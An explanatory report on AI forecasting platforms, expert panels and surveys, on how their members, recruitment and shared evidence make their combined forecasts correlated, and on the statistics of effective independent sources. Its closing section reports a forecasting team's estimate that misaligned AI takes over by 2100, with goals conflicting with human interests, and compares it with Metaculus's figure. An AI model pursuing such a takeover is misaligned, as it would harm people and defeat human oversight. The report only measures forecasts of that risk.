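# Overlapping membership and shared information among AI forecasting platforms, panels and surveys

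## The sources and how each produces its forecast

Online platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold collect predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) from anyone who signs up. Research groups recruit panels of specialists, or of people with an unusually good forecasting record, to answer questions. Other groups survey researchers who have published AI papers. All of them publish a combined forecast, which is a single number that represents many people's answers. This report calls any platform, panel or survey that does so a "source".

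Suppose a forecasting platform gives a 40 percent chance that AI systems will pass some milestone within ten years, a panel of superforecasters (people with a certified record of high accuracy) gives 35 percent, and a survey of AI researchers gives 45 percent. Such agreement is common, but the three groups may not be independent. Some panel members may also forecast on the platform, the panel and the survey may have found their participants in the same few institutions, and nearly everyone may have read the same reports before answering. In that case, the three forecasts would represent fewer than three independent opinions, possibly not many more than one. To work out how many, the reader needs to know who answered, how they came to take part, what they stood to gain, and how each source processed their answers.

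### From many answers to one number

Most sources use a median, a weighted average or a market price. Metaculus explains its method with an example in which three imaginary forecasters put the chance of an event at 80, 60 and 20 percent.

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, here 60. The plain average is 53. If Cedar's answer drops from 20 to 1, the average falls to 47 and the median stays at 60. The median's resistance to a single extreme answer is useful, but it is also a disadvantage, because Cedar may know something the others don't. The median also depends on who is taking part. In the Metaculus example, Bailey withdraws after the third day, which leaves 80 and 20, and the combined forecast falls from 60 to the midpoint, 50, even though nobody has learned anything or changed their mind.

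A weighted average gives some people's forecasts more weight than others'. If Alex has the best record and gets three times the weight of each of the others, the result is (3 × 80 + 60 + 20) / 5, or 64. Weights can be based on past accuracy, and Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) note that many methods of combining forecasts can use such weights. They can also be based on how recent a forecast is, and survey teams can use them to make their respondents resemble a wider population. A weighted median is the answer with half of the total weight on either side.

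Traders set a market price by buying and selling shares that pay 1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. A trader who sees a price of 0.50 and believes that the chance is 60 percent expects to gain 0.10 on each share, so she buys, and her buying pushes the price up. She stops when the price reaches her own estimate, or when she runs out of money or is unwilling to risk more. The price therefore gives more weight to people who stake more. *Metaculus and medians* quotes a friend of its author who objected that Metaculus users cannot size their bets, so someone talking nonsense counts as much as an expert. That objection seems right, though a large stake can reflect a large bankroll or a taste for risk as well as knowledge.

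A shared participant's influence depends on how each source produces its forecast. Someone who answers two large surveys shifts each median by at most one place in the ranked answers, but the same person with a large stake in a thinly traded market may set the price almost alone.

### Platforms and markets open to anyone

Metaculus is probably the platform that writers on AI timelines cite most. Anyone can register and submit a probability, and nobody stakes money. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, its forecasters are motivated by places on yearly accuracy leaderboards, medals and cash prizes in tournaments, and the satisfaction of being right. They are therefore a self-selected group of people who enjoy forecasting, and the site's stated focus areas, which include AI and effective altruism, presumably affect who takes part.

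The scoring starts from the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. If the event in the example happens, Alex scores ln 0.8 = −0.22, Bailey −0.51 and Cedar −1.61. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the Peer score as the average difference between one forecaster's log score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100. If all three forecasts stood for the whole life of the question, Alex would get about +84, Bailey +41 and Cedar −124, which sum to zero apart from rounding. In tournaments under the rules of March 2024, a forecaster's share of the prize money is proportional to the square of their summed Peer scores, and forecasters with a negative sum get nothing.

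Those scores reward individuals but do not affect the combined forecast. The community prediction, the figure that Metaculus displays and journalists quote, is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts and by default leaves out bots. Metaculus used to compute a second figure, the Metaculus Prediction, by weighting users according to their past accuracy and then extremizing the result (pushing it away from the middle). The company deprecated that figure in November 2024. The two figures had scored almost identically on questions that resolved in 2021.

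Manifold users trade with play money, called "mana", instead of submitting probabilities. New users receive 1,000 mana and can buy more with real money, but they cannot convert mana into cash. Anyone can open a market on any question, and whoever opens it normally decides how it resolves, though moderators can overrule them. Manifold fills each trade first from other users' standing orders and then through an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and raises it as people buy. The displayed probability is the current price. The more mana there is in a market's liquidity pool, the harder it is for one person to move that probability. Mana is an imperfect measure of skill because users also earn it for daily betting streaks and for referring friends.

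Manifold tried cash-like "sweepstakes" prizes, then returned to play money. In the letter announcing the return, it told investors that a significant fraction of its active users came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few finance firms. It said it would now deliberately recruit from the technology and finance sectors, and that it planned to become the leading platform for AI forecasting. Manifold had reason to make its users sound impressive to investors, but the plan to recruit from those sectors is stated policy. Its users are therefore not an arbitrary crowd, even though registration is free.

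Polymarket and Kalshi run similar markets with real money. Their traders can lose savings or profit from knowing more than others, which in principle attracts informed people who have no interest in forecasting as a hobby. Kalshi operates in the United States and is the country's biggest prediction market, according to Bloomberg's *Kalshi Claims ‘Extortion,’ Then Recants in Feud Over User Losses* (2026). Polymarket developed offshore. By January 2026, trading on such markets had reached billions of dollars a month. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* attributed 81 percent of Kalshi's volume and 37 percent of Polymarket's to sports, so a site with heavy trading overall can still have little trading on AI questions.

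### Panels and surveys by invitation

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) explains that most superforecasters earned the title by finishing a year in the top 2 percent for accuracy in a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Each season lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions, and final rank was the only criterion for selection. Others qualified later through Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site run by Good Judgment Inc., which keeps the list of superforecasters and adds to it. The selection does not test knowledge of AI. For the study of overlap, the list matters more as a pool from which other projects recruit than as a source with its own standing forecast. What superforecasters earn and how their answers are combined into one number depend on the project.

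The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has drawn on this pool more than once. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, made up of 89 superforecasters and 80 invited experts. Only 32 of the experts specialised in AI. The others worked on biological, nuclear or climate risk, or on long-run risks to humanity in general. FRI put participants into teams to argue, and offered rewards for explanation and persuasion as well as for forecasts. It reported medians by group, so a figure on AI attributed to "the XPT experts" may cover either the 32 AI specialists or all 80 experts.

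FRI's larger project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025 as a roughly monthly survey of five or six questions. In its first three waves, 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered at least once. The experts were 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists. FRI chose which experts to invite using citation counts, top-rated conference papers, staff at AI companies and think tanks, and similar sources, then let invitees recommend others. It recruited the superforecasters from Good Judgment Inc. and the members of the public from people who had worked hard in its earlier online studies.

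Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, superforecasters receive $1,000, and members of the public receive $8 per survey. All can also win prizes for accuracy and for well-written reasons. The accuracy prizes use scoring rules under which people do best by reporting what they believe. These rules can only work when the answer is known reasonably soon, or when the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) substitutes something it can measure, such as the panel's own later opinion. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the eighth wave, which asked whether, and when, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, rather than asking directly when it would exist. Forecasting a panel's future verdict is a slightly different task from forecasting the event, and the difference has caused problems. FRI revised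 both its first report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, because of an error in how it had handled a question of this type.

LEAP's headline figure is usually a median of medians. Each expert gives the value they think the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below, and FRI reports the median of those values. When probabilities across several scenarios must sum to 100, FRI reports the average instead, because the medians may not sum to 100. The headline figure doesn't show how much experts disagree or how uncertain each one is. Across the first three waves, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51 percent of the variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

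Before taking the median, FRI reweights the experts. Fewer than one in ten of the roughly 4,000 people on the lists took part, so those who did may be unrepresentative. People at top AI labs made up 18 percent of the target population but 8 percent of those who answered the first wave. FRI uses raking, a standard polling method that repeatedly adjusts everyone's weight until the shares on several traits are all close to their targets. These traits include age, experience, continent and ties to effective altruism. After raking, the lab employees counted for 16 percent, so their answers each counted a little more than twice as much as those of other respondents. FRI found that the headline results barely changed, which is somewhat reassuring, though raking can correct only for recorded traits.

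AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published at leading machine-learning conferences about when they expect various milestones. Respondents do not need a forecasting record. They may be paid for taking part, but Murphy and colleagues point out that the payment does not depend on accuracy. The survey team fits a smooth probability curve to each respondent's answers and averages the curves, so extreme answers affect the result more than they would if the team took a median. Some people have answered more than one edition, so the editions are not entirely separate samples. The 2022 survey team matched some respondents to their earlier answers, which helps track how their views changed.

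### Three kinds of overlap

Two sources overlap in membership when the same person answers in both. LEAP's superforecasters come from Good Judgment's list, so a Good Judgment forecast and LEAP's superforecaster median draw on one pool of people. When FRI published LEAP's fifth wave in February 2026, Good Judgment responded with *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), in effect a commentary on how people from its own list had answered another organisation's survey. Anyone with both lists of names could count the overlap by comparing them.

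Some sources recruit different people from the same institutions or social circle, which is harder to see than shared membership. LEAP and AI Impacts both look for computer scientists among the authors at leading AI conferences. Twenty of LEAP's 76 industry experts work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and Manifold lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the employers of its active users. One of the Pro Forecasters whom Metaculus offers to clients co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank whose staff also sit on LEAP's policy panel. This doesn't show that anyone answered twice, but people with the same training and colleagues may lean the same way. That concern arises most often over participants' ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members work on risks from AI.

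Forecasters can share information even if they belong to different platforms and have different backgrounds. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a chart of the longest software tasks the best models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. LEAP's eighth wave included a question on this measure and gave panelists the current value, 1.5 hours at an 80 percent success rate. On May 8, 2026, while the survey was still open, METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Panelists who had not yet answered could look up the new figure, as could Metaculus users and Manifold traders. Their forecasts would then move together, which would be justified if the figure was sound but would spread the error to all three groups if METR had made a mistake.

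The remedy depends on the kind of overlap. Removing duplicate names only deals with shared people. Recruiting from new places, or reweighting on recorded traits, may reduce the effect of a common background. Neither approach does much about the METR chart, because a panel of strangers would have read it too. The kinds of overlap also tend to occur together. A person who answers in two sources is influenced by the same colleagues and reading in both, so one cannot measure each kind separately and add up the results.

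## What independence means and how much correlation costs

Shared members, backgrounds and reading make sources more likely to be wrong together, so a second or third source adds less than it appears to. Working out how much less requires being clear about what "independent" means, because people use the word in at least three senses.

Two sources can be independent in one sense but not in another. In everyday use, sources are independent if they have no causal contact, meaning that they share no members, their members don't discuss the question with one another, and neither group sees the other's forecast before answering. Statisticians usually mean conditional independence given the outcome, which holds if someone who already knew the outcome could learn nothing more about one forecast by seeing the other. People who study forecasting records often look instead at whether the errors are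 uncorrelated, so that a miss by one source doesn't help predict the direction of the other's miss.

### Why good sources agree

Suppose two forecasters answer every question with either 80 percent or 20 percent. Half of the events happen, and each forecaster is on the right side four times in five, so their probabilities are accurate in the long run. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 64 percent of the questions (0.8 × 0.8) and both will be wrong on 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2), so they will give the same answer 68 percent of the time. Two people guessing at random would agree only half the time. If each forecaster were right 95 percent of the time, they would agree on about 90 percent of the questions.

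Two competent forecasters tend to agree because both are tracking the truth. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, explain this with jurors. If one competent juror believes the defendant is guilty, the defendant is more likely to be guilty, so a second competent juror is more likely to believe it too. Competent people's opinions should therefore be correlated. Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, object on related grounds to a method that gives climate models less weight when their outputs are too similar. The method can penalise models that agree because they are all accurate.

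If Metaculus, LEAP and a survey of researchers give similar dates for a milestone, the similarity doesn't prove that they overlap or that they are accurate. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) examined expert panels whose questions had known answers and found that agreement among the experts did not predict how well a panel performed.

Testing for conditional independence requires holding the outcome fixed. Among the events that happened in the example, the second forecaster is wrong on 20 percent overall and on 20 percent of those the first forecaster missed. If the second figure were 60 percent, the two forecasters would be dependent, even if they rarely spoke to each other. In symbols, two reports A and B are conditionally independent given the outcome S if P(A and B | S) = P(A | S) × P(B | S).

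### Common causes and contact

Two sources can fail this test without any contact. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine jurors who see more good in a defendant when the weather is sunny. Even if we know that the defendant is innocent, one juror's vote to acquit is evidence of sunshine, which makes a second vote to acquit more likely.

Jurors' votes can have a common cause that is irrelevant to guilt, such as the weather, or one that is relevant, such as good evidence they all heard. Votes that are independent given the evidence may still not be independent given the truth. In Dietrich and List (2004), *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, an observer who knows that a defendant is guilty learns that the first ten jurors have voted "not guilty". The observer should infer that the evidence in court was misleading and expect the eleventh juror to get it wrong too.

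Shared evidence limits how accurate a large group can be. Suppose the available evidence points towards the truth 90 percent of the time, and each forecaster reads it correctly 80 percent of the time. A single forecaster is then right 74 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, since misreading misleading evidence gives the right answer). If each forecaster had separate evidence and was still right 74 percent of the time, the majority of a large enough group would almost always be right. Dietrich and List prove that when all the forecasters have the same evidence, the majority's reliability approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, here 90 percent. Adding forecasters cancels out mistakes in reading the evidence but doesn't correct for misleading evidence. If forecasters all relied on METR's chart of AI task lengths, adding more of them would likewise not correct for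 an error in the chart.

Contact between experts doesn't necessarily destroy information. Fernandes (2024), in *Combining Combined Forecasts*, models experts who see some of each other's estimates, average them with their own, and report the result. Suppose three experts begin with 1, 5 and 3. If everyone hears everyone, all three report 3. The average is still 3, and each report now combines what all three knew, but the reports are not separate confirmations. If the expert who said 5 talks to both of the others but they don't talk to each other, the reports become 3, 3 and 4, and the average rises to 3.33. The best-connected expert's estimate has counted for more than the others, though nobody has shown that she knows more. Among connected networks, Fernandes finds the least distortion where everyone hears the same number of people.

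### What error correlation leaves out

For a quantity such as a date or a benchmark score, the error is the forecast minus the true value. If two forecasts are unbiased and conditionally independent given the true value, their errors are uncorrelated. The reverse holds when the errors are jointly normal, but not in general.

An error correlation doesn't measure bias that the sources share, so one has to look for that separately. The usual correlation coefficient subtracts each source's average error before comparing the sources. If every source dates milestones five years too late on average, the subtraction removes the five years, and the correlation can be zero even though all the sources are wrong in the same direction.

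The other problem affects probabilities. In the example with 80 and 20 percent, the error is the stated probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Because both forecasters are uncertain, they are both too low when the event happens, by 0.2 or 0.8, and both too high when it doesn't. This gives their errors a correlation of 0.64 across all the questions, although the forecasters are conditionally independent by construction. A fair measure calculates the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't, and in this example it is zero in both groups. Anyone who calculates error correlations from resolved yes-or-no questions without separating them by outcome will find spurious dependence.

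### The effective number of sources

Suppose that N sources each estimate the same quantity. Each estimate is the truth plus an error that averages zero and has variance σ² (the average squared error), and the correlation between any two sources' errors is ρ. To find the variance of the average, add up the N individual variances and the N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ², and divide by N²:

Variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (σ²/N) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

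If ρ is zero, the variance of the average is σ²/N, which approaches zero as sources are added. If ρ is positive, the variance never falls below ρσ². For example, if each source's estimate of when a milestone will arrive has a typical error of six years, σ² is 36. Averaging three independent sources cuts the typical error to about 3.5 years. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging three sources cuts it only to about 4.9 years, and even an unlimited number would cut it only to about 4.2.

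Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, expressed this loss as a smaller number of independent sources that would be just as informative. The average of n independent sources has variance σ²/n. Setting this equal to the variance above gives

n = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

which is the effective number of sources. As N grows, n approaches 1/ρ and can't exceed it. Clemen and Winkler describe the upper limits that come out of their analysis as "remarkably low", and the table bears them out.

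| Error correlation ρ | 3 sources | 10 sources | 100 sources | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

At a correlation of 0.5, going from three sources to a hundred adds the equivalent of about half an independent source. Reducing the correlation among the original three from 0.5 to 0.2 adds slightly more. Someone deciding which source to consult next should therefore consider how much it differs from the sources they already have, as well as how good it is.

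Correlations this high are not unusual among experts. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, describe a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine estimated the magazine's annual advertising pages. The average correlation between two people's estimates was 0.60. They also cite correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling.

The *Time* figure should not go into Clemen and Winkler's formula, however, because it is a correlation between estimates, and it arises partly because the staff were tracking the same real number. Broomell and Budescu give a second formula, from earlier work by Hogarth, that does use correlations between estimates. It has the same algebraic form, but it gives the share of the variation in the truth that the group's average accounts for, divided by the share that a typical member's estimate accounts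 for. For the 13 staff at *Time*, this ratio is about 1.6.

### What the formula assumes

The derivation assumes that all the sources are unbiased, equally accurate, and equally correlated with one another. The variance of the average doesn't depend on the shape of the error distribution, but Clemen and Winkler's stronger interpretation, that n independent sources would leave a decision maker exactly as well informed as the correlated ones, relies on normally distributed errors.

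Equal correlation is the least realistic assumption for AI forecasts. Two sources might recruit from the same list while a third is unrelated to both. If the errors of the first two have a correlation of 0.8 and the third's errors are uncorrelated with theirs, a plain average of the three is worth 1.96 independent sources. The formula gives the same result if ρ is the average of the three correlations. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) shows that when experts fall into independent clusters, the best method is to average within each cluster and then take a weighted average of the results. Here the third source would get 47 percent of the weight and the other two would share the rest, for an effective number of 2.11, which is better than the plain average.

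The best weights also depend on the quality of each source, and a poor source may deserve very little weight even if it is independent of all the others.

Assuming there is no shared bias is more dangerous, because an effective number can make a group look trustworthy when it isn't. Annan and Hargreaves discuss a claim that one collection of climate models contained eight "effectively independent" models. The models' estimates of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles ran from 2.1 to 4.4 °C. If eight models were independent and each was equally likely to be too high or too low, there would be a 1 in 128 chance that all eight fell on the same side of the truth, so their range would contain the true value with 99 percent probability. Annan and Hargreaves find this much too confident, given the limitations that all climate models share. The same caution applies to a handful of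 AI forecasts, even after a correction for correlation.

### Three sources that each say 80 percent

The formula also works for probabilities, with odds in place of dates. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 80 percent is 4 to 1. Suppose we think an event is as likely as not, and then three sources each give it a probability of 80 percent. Taken alone, each source moves the odds from even to 4 to 1, a factor of 4.

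If the sources are conditionally independent, we can multiply the factors using Bayes' rule, which gives odds of 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5 percent. This should be higher than any of the three forecasts, because three separate bodies of evidence support the same conclusion. If the three sources are really the same source, the second and third add nothing, and the odds stay at 4 to 1.

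Kahn (2004), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, derives the result for cases in between. His model assumes that, given the outcome, the logarithms of the forecasters' odds follow a normal distribution. If the forecasters are equally good, their stated probabilities are accurate in the long run, and every pair has the same correlation ρ given the outcome, the factor of 4 is raised to the power of the effective number of sources.

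| Sources that each say 80 percent | Effective number | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, independent | 3 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
| Three, ρ = 0.5 | 1.5 | 8 to 1 | 88.9% |
| Three, identical | 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Unlimited, ρ = 0.5 | 2 | 16 to 1 | 94.1% |

If sources that each give 80 percent are correlated at ρ = 0.5, combining them cannot raise a reader's probability above 94.1 percent, however many there are. Three independent sources would raise it to about 98.5 percent. A reader who wrongly treats three of the correlated sources as independent will therefore expect to be wrong about once in 65 times, when the correct figure is once in nine.

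Kahn gives a smaller example with two slightly overconfident forecasters, one at 70 percent and one at 80. The best combined forecast is 76 percent if they are almost perfectly correlated and 88 percent if they are independent. He also simulated groups of up to ten forecasters. Multiplying their factors as if they were independent worked as well as his full model when they were independent, but the accuracy of this method fell steeply as the correlation and the number of forecasters increased.

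The starting point matters as much as the correlation. If we had begun at 20 percent, or odds of 1:4, one forecast of 80 percent would have multiplied the odds by 16. Three such forecasts at ρ = 0.5 would have multiplied them by 64, from 1:4 to 16:1. If everyone had begun at 80 percent, forecasts of 80 percent would have added no evidence, and the answer would be 80 percent whatever the correlation. The starting point is fairly clear for coin tosses or annual rainfall, but people can reasonably disagree about it for the arrival of a technology that has never existed, and so about how much evidence a forecast of 80 percent represents.

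### Forecasters who see parts of the same evidence

The partial-evidence model is probably the clearest picture of shared information, and it shows where the correlation comes from, which a single value of ρ does not. Babichenko and Garber (2018), in *Learning of Optimal Forecast Aggregation in Partial Evidence Environments*, describe a pool of signals that are conditionally independent given the outcome. Each forecaster sees only some of the signals. All the forecasters start from the same probability, update correctly on what they see, and honestly report the result to a reader who sees only the forecasts.

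Their example starts from even odds and has three signals, each of which points the right way three times in four. A favourable signal multiplies the odds by 3, and an unfavourable one divides them by 3. The first forecaster sees signals one and two, and the second sees signals two and three. If all three signals are favourable, each forecaster arrives at 9 to 1, or 90 percent. Multiplying the two forecasters' odds gives 81 to 1, but the three signals support only 27 to 1, because the multiplication double-counts signal two.

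Overlap can hide evidence as well as exaggerate it. Suppose signal two is favourable and the other two are not. Each forecaster sees one favourable and one unfavourable signal, so both say 50 percent, but the correct probability given all three signals is 25 percent. If the signals are reversed, both forecasters still say 50 percent, but the correct probability is 75 percent. One or the other of these cases comes up almost one time in five. The reader can't tell them apart from the two forecasts alone, even with complete knowledge of how the signals work and an unlimited record of past forecasts.

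In the model, ρ is the correlation between two forecasters' log-odds, given the outcome. If all signals are equally informative and every forecaster sees the same number, ρ equals the share of one forecaster's signals that the other also sees. In the example, the two forecasters share one signal out of two, so ρ is 0.5.

Suppose that the three forecasters who said 80 percent had all read the same public report and that each also had one private piece of evidence, so that ρ is again 0.5. If the report and each private item multiply the odds by 2, every forecaster says 4 to 1, and the pooled evidence supports 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16 to 1. If the report multiplies the odds by 4 and the private items are uninformative, every forecaster still says 4 to 1, and the pooled evidence also supports 4 to 1. If the report is uninformative and each private item multiplies the odds by 4, the pooled evidence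 supports 64 to 1. A reader who sees only the three identical forecasts can't tell which of these is true. The agreement makes it more likely that most of the evidence came from the shared report, and Kahn's answer of 8 to 1 allows for that.

The ceiling of 1/ρ therefore applies to someone who has only the forecasts. A reader who has also read the report, and can judge how informative it is, can count it once and then add each forecaster's private evidence. This is a good reason to read the written explanations that LEAP awards prizes for, if they separate what the panelist alone knows from what everyone knows.

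*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) uses a continuous version of the same picture to work out when extremizing helps. It represents everything that could bear on the outcome as a line of length 1. Each forecaster knows some portion of the line, and two forecasters' portions may overlap. How much each forecaster knows and how much two forecasters share are separate quantities, but they constrain each other. Two forecasters who each know 30 percent of the line may share none of it, while two who each know 90 percent must share at least 80 percent of it, because there isn't room for less. Heavy overlap can therefore be a sign that both forecasters are well informed. In that case a second forecast adds little, mainly because the first was already close to the best anyone could do.

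Real forecasters don't fit these models exactly. Two people can read the same report and draw different conclusions from it, so their forecasts may be less alike than their reading lists. Forecasts based on different sources may also be more alike than expected, because the sources themselves can be correlated. Broomell and Budescu model judges who combine several pieces of evidence with different weights, and they find that the correlation between the pieces of evidence is central to how closely the judges agree. Two judges might each rely entirely on a different benchmark and so share no sources. If scores on the two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.8, the judges' estimates will also have a correlation of 0.8, apart from any random error of their own.

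## Forecasters who take part in several sources

The most direct link between two sources is a person who answers in both. Such people are easy to find among highly ranked forecasters. Samotsvety, a small forecasting team, became known for finishing first in 2020 and 2021 on INFER, a forecasting platform that began as CSET-Foretell. At least eight of its members are superforecasters, and most list a Good Judgment Open score in their team profiles, most of which date from May 2023. One member, who uses the name belikewater, is a superforecaster and an INFER Pro forecaster who was also active on Metaculus and Manifold. Juan Cambeiro was a superforecaster and an analyst for Metaculus. Molly Hickman, one of INFER's most successful forecasters, worked as a data analyst at FRI.

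The profiles are a poor guide to how common it is for forecasters to take part in several sources, because Samotsvety looked for people with strong records on forecasting platforms. Its members are therefore more likely than ordinary users to have tried several. Samotsvety gives no figure for how many users Metaculus, Manifold and Good Judgment share, and pseudonyms such as belikewater make it hard for anyone outside the companies to count them accurately.

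### One pool, several studies

FRI has repeatedly used the superforecaster pool, so some people have probably taken part in more than one of its studies. For *ForecastBench*, Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) asked superforecasters to answer 200 questions to compare their forecasts with those of AI systems. For a later FRI project, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) contacted 54 superforecasters through "existing connections", and 38 completed the survey. The project's account of recruitment doesn't include the number of those 38 who also belonged to LEAP. Some overlap seems very likely, but the number could be anything from zero to 38.

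The team took more care to avoid overlap when inviting at least some of the economists. It worked down a list of authors ranked by citations and, after the first ten names, skipped every third person because another project had invited those people from the same list. That project may have been LEAP, which also recruited economists. Skipping these names kept the two sets of invitations from that list separate, though someone could still have joined the other project another way.

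The surveys also share authors. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster, coauthored both LEAP and the economics survey. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he gives a 40 percent chance that AI will solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2030. That is about twice the median among LEAP's superforecasters, which was 20.5 percent. Mayland thought the others might have given less weight to an optimistic statement by the head of Google DeepMind, or might never have seen it.

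### What shared members do to two averages

Suppose two crowds of n₁ and n₂ people have m members in common. Every answer counts equally, every person's error has variance σ², and different people's errors are unrelated. A shared member gives the same answer in both crowds.

The errors of the two averages have variances σ²/n₁ and σ²/n₂. To find their covariance, pair each person in the first crowd with each person in the second. The pairs of different people contribute nothing, because their errors are unrelated. Only the m pairs that match a shared member with themselves contribute, so the covariance is mσ²/(n₁n₂). Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

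Correlation = m / √(n₁n₂)

Suppose a panel has 60 superforecasters, and 20 of them also answer a question on a platform with 1,900 forecasters. The correlation is 20 / √(60 × 1,900), or about 0.06. It is low because those 20 people, though a third of the panel, make up only about 1 percent of the platform's crowd. Even if all 60 used the platform, the correlation would be only 0.18. For large crowds, the formula also holds approximately when both sources report a median.

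Shared members matter more when both groups are small. The correlation from shared membership would be zero if none of the 38 superforecasters in FRI's economics survey were among LEAP's 60, and 38 / √(38 × 60), or 0.80, if all of them were. If both studies drew at random from a pool of 200 people, they would share about 11 members, which gives a correlation of 0.24. The real figure may well be higher, since people who agree to one long survey are probably more likely to agree to another.

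In February 2026, FRI gave LEAP a shortened version of the economics survey, which provides some indirect evidence about these two groups. LEAP's superforecasters gave a median 26 percent chance that AI progress would be slow up to 2030, compared with 40.5 percent in the economics survey. Either the two groups contained quite different people, or many of the same people gave different answers. Timing may explain part of the difference, because the economics survey opened in October 2025.

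The formula assumes that a shared member makes the same error in both places, but people may answer differently in each. If a typical member's two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the averages is half as large as the formula gives. The economics survey took eight hours on average and paid superforecasters $60 an hour. Someone who spends a day on a survey like that may spend a minute on the corresponding Metaculus question.

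The formula's other large assumption is that different people's errors are unrelated. If those errors are related, two crowds can be strongly dependent even if they have no members in common.

### When a few people carry most of the weight

Many sources don't weight everyone equally. If person i has weight wᵢ in one source and vᵢ in the other, the correlation becomes

Correlation = Σwᵢvᵢ / √(Σwᵢ² × Σvᵢ²)

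Only shared members contribute to the top of the fraction, because everyone else has a weight of zero in one of the two sources.

In a hypothetical market, 10 traders each have a weight of 0.05 and 500 others each have a weight of 0.001, so the 10 hold half of the total weight. The 10 also sit on an equally weighted panel of 60, where each member has a weight of 1/60. The numerator of the correlation is 10 × 0.05 × 1/60, or 0.0083. The sum of squared weights is 0.0255 for the market and 0.0167 for the panel, so the correlation is 0.0083 / √(0.0255 × 0.0167), or about 0.40.

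If all traders had equal weight in the market, the same 10 people would have produced a correlation of about 0.06. The concentration also raises the market's expected error, so that its 510 traders have the same expected error as about 39 equally weighted people.

A market price isn't exactly a weighted average, and the traders with the most money may not be the ones who trade on a given question. The example is still a better guide to what to look for than a count of shared names, because ten shared members who hardly ever trade would barely affect the price.

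A milder version of this could occur on Metaculus, where recency weighting gives people who update often more weight than people who answered once and left. If panels recruit mainly frequent forecasters, shared members will have a disproportionate influence on Metaculus forecasts.

### Samotsvety's estimate and the Metaculus figure

In 2022, eleven members of Samotsvety estimated the chance that misaligned AI (AI with goals that conflict with human interests) would take over by 2100 if no other catastrophe came first. Their combined estimate was 25 percent. A reader pointed out that Metaculus' figure for AI catastrophe was between 2 and 2.5 percent, about a tenth as high.

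The two numbers differed even though members of Samotsvety had forecast on Metaculus. Eli Lifland, a founding member who collected and published the estimates, had come second in one Metaculus tournament and first in another, according to Samotsvety. The shared-member formula shows why this overlap didn't bring the numbers together. When a small group belongs entirely to a larger crowd, m equals n₁, and the correlation is √(n₁/n₂). Eleven people within a crowd of 1,100 would give a correlation of only 0.1.

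Differences between the questions may explain some of the gap. The Metaculus figure came from a series on global catastrophes, and an AI takeover might not meet the series' definition of one. Scoring also works poorly for human extinction, because no forecaster could be penalized afterwards for giving it a low probability. These differences probably don't explain a tenfold gap.

Lifland gave two reasons for putting little weight on Metaculus' views about AI. He mainly objected that the site encourages shallow forecasts on many questions. He guessed that fewer than 20 percent of those who forecast on AI there had done work equivalent to reading Joe Carlsmith's long report on the risk from power-seeking AI. He also objected that anyone with an account can contribute to the forecast, rather than only a select group with good records.

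The first reason seems stronger because it explains how the same person could contribute a quick guess to one source and a considered view to another, though the 20 percent is Lifland's untested guess. The second seems weaker because, as Lifland acknowledged, Metaculus' old record-weighted forecast had been only slightly more accurate than the ordinary community prediction. He was also comparing his own team with a rival, and Samotsvety's impressive record on short-range questions can't show which group is better at forecasting events in 2100.

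The eleven forecasts behind Samotsvety's figure weren't independent either. Most of the members had at least read Carlsmith's report, and the team had discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. Their forecasts still ranged from 3 to 91.5 percent. Lifland dropped the highest and lowest and averaged the log-odds of the rest. He also calculated a figure for the five members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before joining. That figure was 14 percent, still about six times the Metaculus figure.

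A gap this large shows that two sources can share some members and still disagree. It doesn't prove that the sources are independent, because one can be consistently higher than the other while both rise and fall together from question to question.

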